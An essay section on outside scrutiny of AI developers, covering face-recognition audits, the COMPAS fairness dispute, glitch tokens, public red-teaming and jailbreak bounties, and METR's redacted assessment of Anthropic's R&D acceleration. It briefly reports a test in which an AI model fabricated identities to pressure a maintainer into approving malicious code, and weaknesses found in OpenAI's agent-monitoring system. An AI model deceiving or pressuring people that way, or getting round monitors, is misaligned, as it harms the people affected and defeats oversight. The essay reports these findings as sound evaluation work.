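All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. The contrast with Amazon and Kairos suggests that public criticism made a difference, but this was not a controlled experiment. Nobody had measured those two companies' earlier error rates, so they may have been improving too. The second test also used the same photographs as the first, so a company could have improved its score on faces like these without improving as much on others.

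Later work gives some reason for this worry. *Saving Face* (2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on several tasks. Microsoft and Amazon, which earlier audits had criticised, did best at classifying gender, the task in those audits. Clarifai, which those audits had not covered, had larger gaps between groups on that task. *Two-Face* (2021) reports that follow-up studies kept finding disparities. IBM stopped developing facial recognition in 2020, but during nationwide protests against racism in policing, so its decision cannot be credited to the audits alone.

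It was easier to show that the software failed than to explain why. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, altered the skin tone in photographs and found that it did not cause the gap. Hair length did not cause it either, but the software treated lip and eye make-up as strong signs that a face was female. Most of these researchers worked at IBM, which had an interest in the answer. Their result does not contradict the audit, which had measured the errors but not established their cause.

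### The dispute over a criminal-risk score

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. ProPublica's reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and compared them with the later criminal records of more than 7,000 people.

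| Over two years | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those not charged with a new crime | 44.9 percent | 23.5 percent |
| Rated low risk, among those charged with a new crime | 28.0 percent | 47.7 percent |
| Charged with a new crime, among those rated higher risk | 63 percent | 59 percent |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows and concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe pointed to the third row, where a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups, and argued that this was the right test of fairness.

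Both sides had calculated correctly. By that October, Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, a team led by Jon Kleinberg had shown that an imperfect score generally cannot satisfy both definitions when one group has a higher rate of new charges. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 500 people in the first and 400 in the second will reoffend. In each group, a score flags 60 percent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend.

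In the first group, the score flags 500 people, of whom 300 reoffend and 200 do not. Those 200 are 40 percent of the group's 500 non-reoffenders. In the second group, it flags 400 people, of whom 240 reoffend and 160 do not. Those 160 are about 27 percent of the group's 600 non-reoffenders. In both groups, 60 percent of the people flagged reoffend, but a person who would not reoffend is much more likely to be flagged in the first group.

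The general formula is *f* = *s* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*). Here *f* is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags, *s* is the share of reoffenders it flags, *v* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *p* is the group's rate of reoffending. If two groups have the same *s* and *v* but different *p*, they must have different *f*.

The mathematics could not show which kind of fairness a court should prefer. The criminal records were also taken at face value. If police were more likely to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, the records overstated the difference between the groups, and the third row of the table would be a poor defence of the score.

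Wisconsin's supreme court cited ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS in July 2016, seven weeks after it was published. The court still let judges consider COMPAS scores, but required any report containing a score to include a warning about its limits, including the questions about race.

### The strings that confused ChatGPT

On 5 February 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, participants in a training programme for alignment researchers, reported on LessWrong that certain strings of text made OpenAI's models behave strangely. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat one Reddit username, it responded as if they had typed "distribute". Older models responded to other strings with evasions or insults.

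A language model divides text into pieces called tokens and represents each as a list of numbers, which training adjusts to capture how people use the token. Rumbelow and Watkins had noticed odd tokens whose lists were close to the average of all the lists. OpenAI probably chose its tokens from text in which these usernames appeared very often, then trained the models on text that hardly contained them. The models would therefore have had a token for each name but never learned how to use it.

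The two researchers could not see inside ChatGPT, but they knew which strings to try because OpenAI had published an earlier model, GPT-2, that used the same tokens as some of its newer ones. Anyone with an account could then repeat the test in a minute. By 14 February the strings no longer had this effect on ChatGPT, apparently because OpenAI had changed it. In 2024 researchers at the AI company Cohere published an automatic way to find such tokens and detected them in many other models.

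### How quickly people acted

Uptake took nine days for the odd strings, seven weeks for the court's warnings about COMPAS and less than seven months for the face-analysis software. It took far longer for the argument that advanced AI could escape human control. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared 13 years after MIRI turned to alignment. The statement on extinction came 20 years after that turn and 58 years after Good's article.

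This fits the idea that outsiders do best when sceptics can easily check their claims, but the cases also differ in what people must give up to act on those claims. OpenAI could fix the strings without giving up anything valuable, whereas people who accept the argument about extinction may have to delay or abandon a very profitable technology. The cases that got a quick response are also famous ones, and nobody has counted the sound audits that companies ignored. Courts kept using COMPAS even though it was also easy to check.

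MIRI's arguments had been available for years, and its leaders were surprised by how readily policymakers listened in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared. Anyone could now see that AI was becoming capable, which was one premise of the argument. They still could not check whether a much more capable system would escape control, and specialists continued to disagree about that.

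## Outside scrutiny of AI developers today

How much outsiders can learn about an AI system depends largely on what the developer lets them see. Anyone with an account could find the strings that made ChatGPT malfunction, but users cannot tell from their accounts how quickly a company's unreleased models are improving.

| Form of access | What outsiders can find | Who controls publication | What stays hidden |
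|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | Harmful, biased or strange answers | The outsider | How the company trained and tested the model, and any models it has not released |
| Open weights | How the model works internally, and whether its safeguards survive changes to it | The outsider | Usually the training data |
| Paid bounties | Ways around a particular safeguard | Usually the company, at least until it has fixed the flaw | Anything the bounty's rules exclude |
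| Contracted testing | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before release | The tester, though the company may have to approve the text | Whatever the contract does not cover |
| Internal data | Trends in unreleased models, and how good the company's own safety evidence is | The evaluator, though the company can redact | Whatever the company withholds or redacts |

When a company releases a model's weights, anyone can download the numbers that make it work, so researchers can study what happens inside it. Arditi and colleagues (2024) examined 13 such models and found that a single pattern of internal activity largely determined whether each refused a harmful request. They could not have shown this by chatting with the models. The finding is awkward for the companies because they cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

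Developers use bounties to direct outsiders to one safeguard. In 2024 Anthropic began testing a filter meant to stop its model from helping people make weapons. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets past the filter on every test question. In the first round, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours and nobody found one. Early in 2025 Anthropic opened a revised filter to public testing for a week, and 339 people took part. Four of them got through all eight levels of the test, one with a universal jailbreak, and the company paid out $55,000. The revised filter also refused fewer harmless questions, so the larger crowd may not be the only reason people broke it.

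Contracted testers often get a model early or see systems the public never uses. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to two recent cases. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. In the other case, two research groups spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but the testers have not verified this.

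One of those groups was METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. Readers of such a report cannot tell what it would have contained without that requirement.

### What public red-teaming has found

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, 2,244 people tried to make eight language models break their rules. They succeeded in about 2,700 of some 17,500 conversations, or 15.5 percent. In a 2025 competition backed by the UK's AI Security Institute, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 attempts worked, or about 3 percent. More tellingly, participants defeated every agent. Neither success rate is comparable with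 curl's confirmed rate, because people who report a flaw to curl believe it is real, while red-teamers expect most attempts to fail.

Other exercises have tried to involve people who are not hackers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three from late 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join the first, a pilot with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide. For the second, the organisers picked testers from the 30 highest scorers to attack office software that four companies had volunteered. In the third, run with Singapore's government, participants looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

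Kennedy and colleagues argue that a company's own testers tend to look for harms the company has already listed, while people from many backgrounds notice other harms. This is plausible, especially for bias in languages that few of the company's staff speak. But they report no count of confirmed problems and no comparison with professional testers, and several of them worked for Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that ran the exercises.

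The instructions testers receive also affect what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single line to several hundred words. Some never defined harm, while others listed categories of it in detail. The researchers then took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An AI attacker used each version to make 100 attacks on each of five models, or 22,500 in all.

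Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Instructions with examples also led to more successful attacks, while those that defined harm explicitly led to fewer. The result on level of detail is more reliable because the experimenters varied it within every set of instructions. Length, examples and definitions were mostly determined by the five original sets, so their effects are hard to separate. People may also respond to instructions differently than an AI attacker does.

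A company can get a reassuring result by giving testers a narrow task. If it tells them to look for weapons advice, it learns little about whether the model harms people in mental distress. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions with the results, because nobody can interpret a count of flaws without knowing what the testers were looking for.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

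Outsiders cannot answer some safety questions by attacking a released model. One such question is how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. If each model helps build the next, companies may produce dangerous systems faster than anyone can test them. In 2026 Anthropic let METR study this question from inside the company.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews. METR's list of what they saw, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it relied on the company's records and staff.

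Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main public evidence was an index combining scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

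METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace had doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

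Outsiders with ordinary accounts could not have settled the question. Mowshowitz points out that the public models' scores alone could be explained by one sudden jump, with no lasting change in pace. The scores of newer, unreleased models make that explanation much less likely.

The access also let METR compare staff's impressions with the data. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An employee may set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days and still wait weeks for a training run, so faster individual work does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

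### What the company removed

Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could not overrule redactions, but had the right to disclose that they had occurred and whether they affected important findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the research down.

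Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He added that the details were commercially sensitive, according to Brinsa, citing the Associated Press. The safety argument is reasonable, because a warning about faster AI research would defeat its purpose if it showed developers how to achieve it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and nobody outside Anthropic and METR can judge how many were necessary for safety.

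The public therefore has to trust METR, and has some reasons to. Anthropic did not pay for the work, though it supplied free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked their work. It also reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Mowshowitz writes that METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed.

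None of this lets a sceptic repeat the analysis. A less restrictive arrangement would give the full report to people who do not compete with Anthropic. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the report, by subpoena if necessary.

### What METR found wrong with Anthropic's own reports

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR (2026) judged in May that the section on automated research in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report had cited a survey of staff about how they used AI, but METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk.

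In a METR experiment with AI tools from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the experiment is still a reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI speeds them up. The February report also relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

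The August report raised a different problem. Its public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the company's numbers that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with the estimate, but readers could easily have thought the speedup was well below two.

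The margin mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at that rate and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

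Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further, concluding from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already passed the factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. That week Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's criticism may have hastened this change, but the company was already close to making it.

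### Evaluators in every laboratory

Anthropic widened outside evaluators' access while METR's assessment was still under way. It announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six people have company equipment and desks, but Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

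Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require something similar of other companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models.

Some critics object to who is making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. The November proposal partly addresses his concern by calling for binding rules. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei himself warned against trusting big technology companies to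 regulate themselves.

According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Rules that cost every company the same amount do favour large ones. A company that hosts embedded evaluators needs secure offices, staff to answer questions and lawyers to review reports, which Anthropic can afford more easily than a small competitor. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to companies that train the most powerful models, but those companies would still have the most influence over the details.

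In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. But he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so he would not be reassured if every company copied them.

Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, believes that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. METR's assessment did well on expertise, but another team could repeat it only if Anthropic let that team in and showed them the same records.

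Congress has not acted on the proposal, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that it met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Stanton thinks legislation has better prospects once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. A state may act first, as *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the Massachusetts Senate has voted to require independent testing of the most capable models for catastrophic risks. The House version has no such requirement, and the two chambers have until 5 January to agree.

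### Permission, money and independence

An independent evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI developer's models or reviews its safety claims. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. This standard doesn't address evaluators' need for the company's permission. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. That risk can influence evaluators even if no company threatens them, because a company can invite a different evaluator next time.

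METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it does not depend on one company's goodwill. But it relies on all of these companies for access, and they share an interest in lenient evaluators. Some of the other evaluators Anthropic lists are less independent. One of them, the consulting firm Accenture, announced a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help clients adopt its models. Industry money does not necessarily ruin research, since car makers helped pay for the Cornell crash studies that exposed faults in their cars. But the Cornell researchers got many of their records from the police, so manufacturers could not take those records away.

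Critics who work without a company's permission or money can be blunt, but they have to rely mainly on what companies publish. Several groups have used this material to grade companies' safety frameworks, which describe how developers will handle severe risks. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their frameworks and on wider issues such as current harms and governance. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores how well companies manage risk. Both published results in July 2025.

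| Company | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35 percent |
| OpenAI | C | 33 percent |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 20 percent |
| Meta | D | 22 percent |
| xAI | D | 18 percent |

The two raters agreed on the best company and on how far it fell short, but they ranked Google DeepMind and Meta in a different order, partly because they measured different things. In the institute's next edition, in December 2025, the best grade was still C+, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI that could threaten human survival. Stelling and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them scores between 8 and 35 percent. They estimated that a company combining the best parts of all 12 would have scored 52 percent, so companies could improve considerably by copying one another.

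These grades depend on how the raters weight their criteria, and companies have since revised their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute is also not neutral, since it organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. A more basic limit is that a framework records a company's promises. A rater can find a vague threshold in a public document, but only someone who had read both versions of Anthropic's August report could discover that the private one was worded with less certainty.

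### Theories written with chatbots

People with no access can send in ideas, and since 2025 AI has made this much easier. Raymond Arnold, a moderator of the forum LessWrong, wrote that year that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent" process they believed they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. Most of the posts looked as if AI had written them. Chatbots tend to encourage users and can put a vague idea into convincing technical language, so an author may sincerely believe the work is important.

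In March 2025, LessWrong adopted a policy asking people who write with AI to spend at least one minute on every 50 words and to leave out anything they have not verified or do not understand. Moderators screen new users' first posts and reject those that read like a chatbot's work. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), the forum member eggsyntax advises people to have a different model criticise their idea in a fresh conversation before they show it to anyone.

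Preprint servers, which publish research before peer review, have also become stricter. In August 2025 Nature reported an estimate that arXiv, the main server for computer science, rejected about 2 percent of submissions as the work of AI or of businesses that sell fake papers. That October arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed them. In January 2026 arXiv made it harder for first-time authors to submit with only a university email address, and many of them now need an established author to vouch for them.

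These rules may be especially harmful to AI safety, because many of the field's early contributions were arguments about future systems rather than experiments. A newcomer with such an argument would now need to satisfy conference reviewers before posting it on arXiv. The vouching rule favours people who already know a researcher.

Moderators understandably reject chatbot-assisted theories for their style, even though this can lose good ideas, because reading them all would take too long. Suppose a forum receives 15 such theories a day, or about 5,500 a year, and one in 500 contains a sound and useful idea. At 20 minutes each, reading them all would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a full-time job, and uncover 11 good ideas, or one for every 160-plus hours of reading. Rejecting everything by its style would take almost no time but lose all 11. Nobody knows the real proportion, since moderators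 who reject a post for its style do not find out whether the idea was right.

This loss is possible, because a moderator who judged by style would have rejected the proof that Liam Price obtained from ChatGPT. Such a moderator may also reject work from people who use a chatbot only to correct their English.

Forums can screen new users more fairly by requiring something checkable than by judging style. They could require code that reproduces a user's result, or a prediction that would fail if the user were wrong. This requirement would exclude most bad theories while still admitting many good ones from strangers. It would have suited the researchers who found the odd strings in ChatGPT, but it would not help someone with a purely theoretical argument. LessWrong publishes a list of rejected posts, so anyone who suspects that the moderators have missed something can check.

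### Whether outsiders will matter more

Some people in AI safety expect researchers outside AI companies to become more important as AI advances. They worry that a small group of employees, working fast and mostly talking to one another, could convince themselves on weak evidence that a dangerous system is safe. Optimists may be more likely to join a company and to be promoted. Employees who object publicly could also lose their salaries and shares or breach confidentiality agreements, and whistleblower laws protect only some of them.

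Outsiders can also do work that the public would not trust a company to do. When a company tests its own model for dangerous abilities, sceptics can suspect it of hiding them to avoid regulation or exaggerating them to impress investors. If governments start to enforce limits on AI, they will need inspectors with no stake in any AI company. An outside group can compare several companies, which no company's own staff can do.

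One argument that outsiders will matter less is that AI speeds up employees' research more, because employees have more computing power and stronger models than anyone else. If employees and outsiders now do equal amounts of safety research, and AI makes employees ten times as productive but outsiders only twice as productive, the outsiders' share falls from a half to a sixth (2/12). The best outsiders may respond by taking jobs at the companies. In the last stages before a very powerful system is ready, only employees will be able to change how it works. Criticism may also become less effective as the evidence becomes more technical, because officials and voters will find it harder to tell who is right.

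Both sides could be correct, since they are partly talking about different jobs. The argument from resources is convincing for inventing new safety techniques, where the amount of work matters, but weaker for checking, because a company's own checks cannot replace an independent one. At Anthropic, a team equivalent to two and a half people found a misleading statement that a much larger company had published about itself, but only because the company had shown them the private report.
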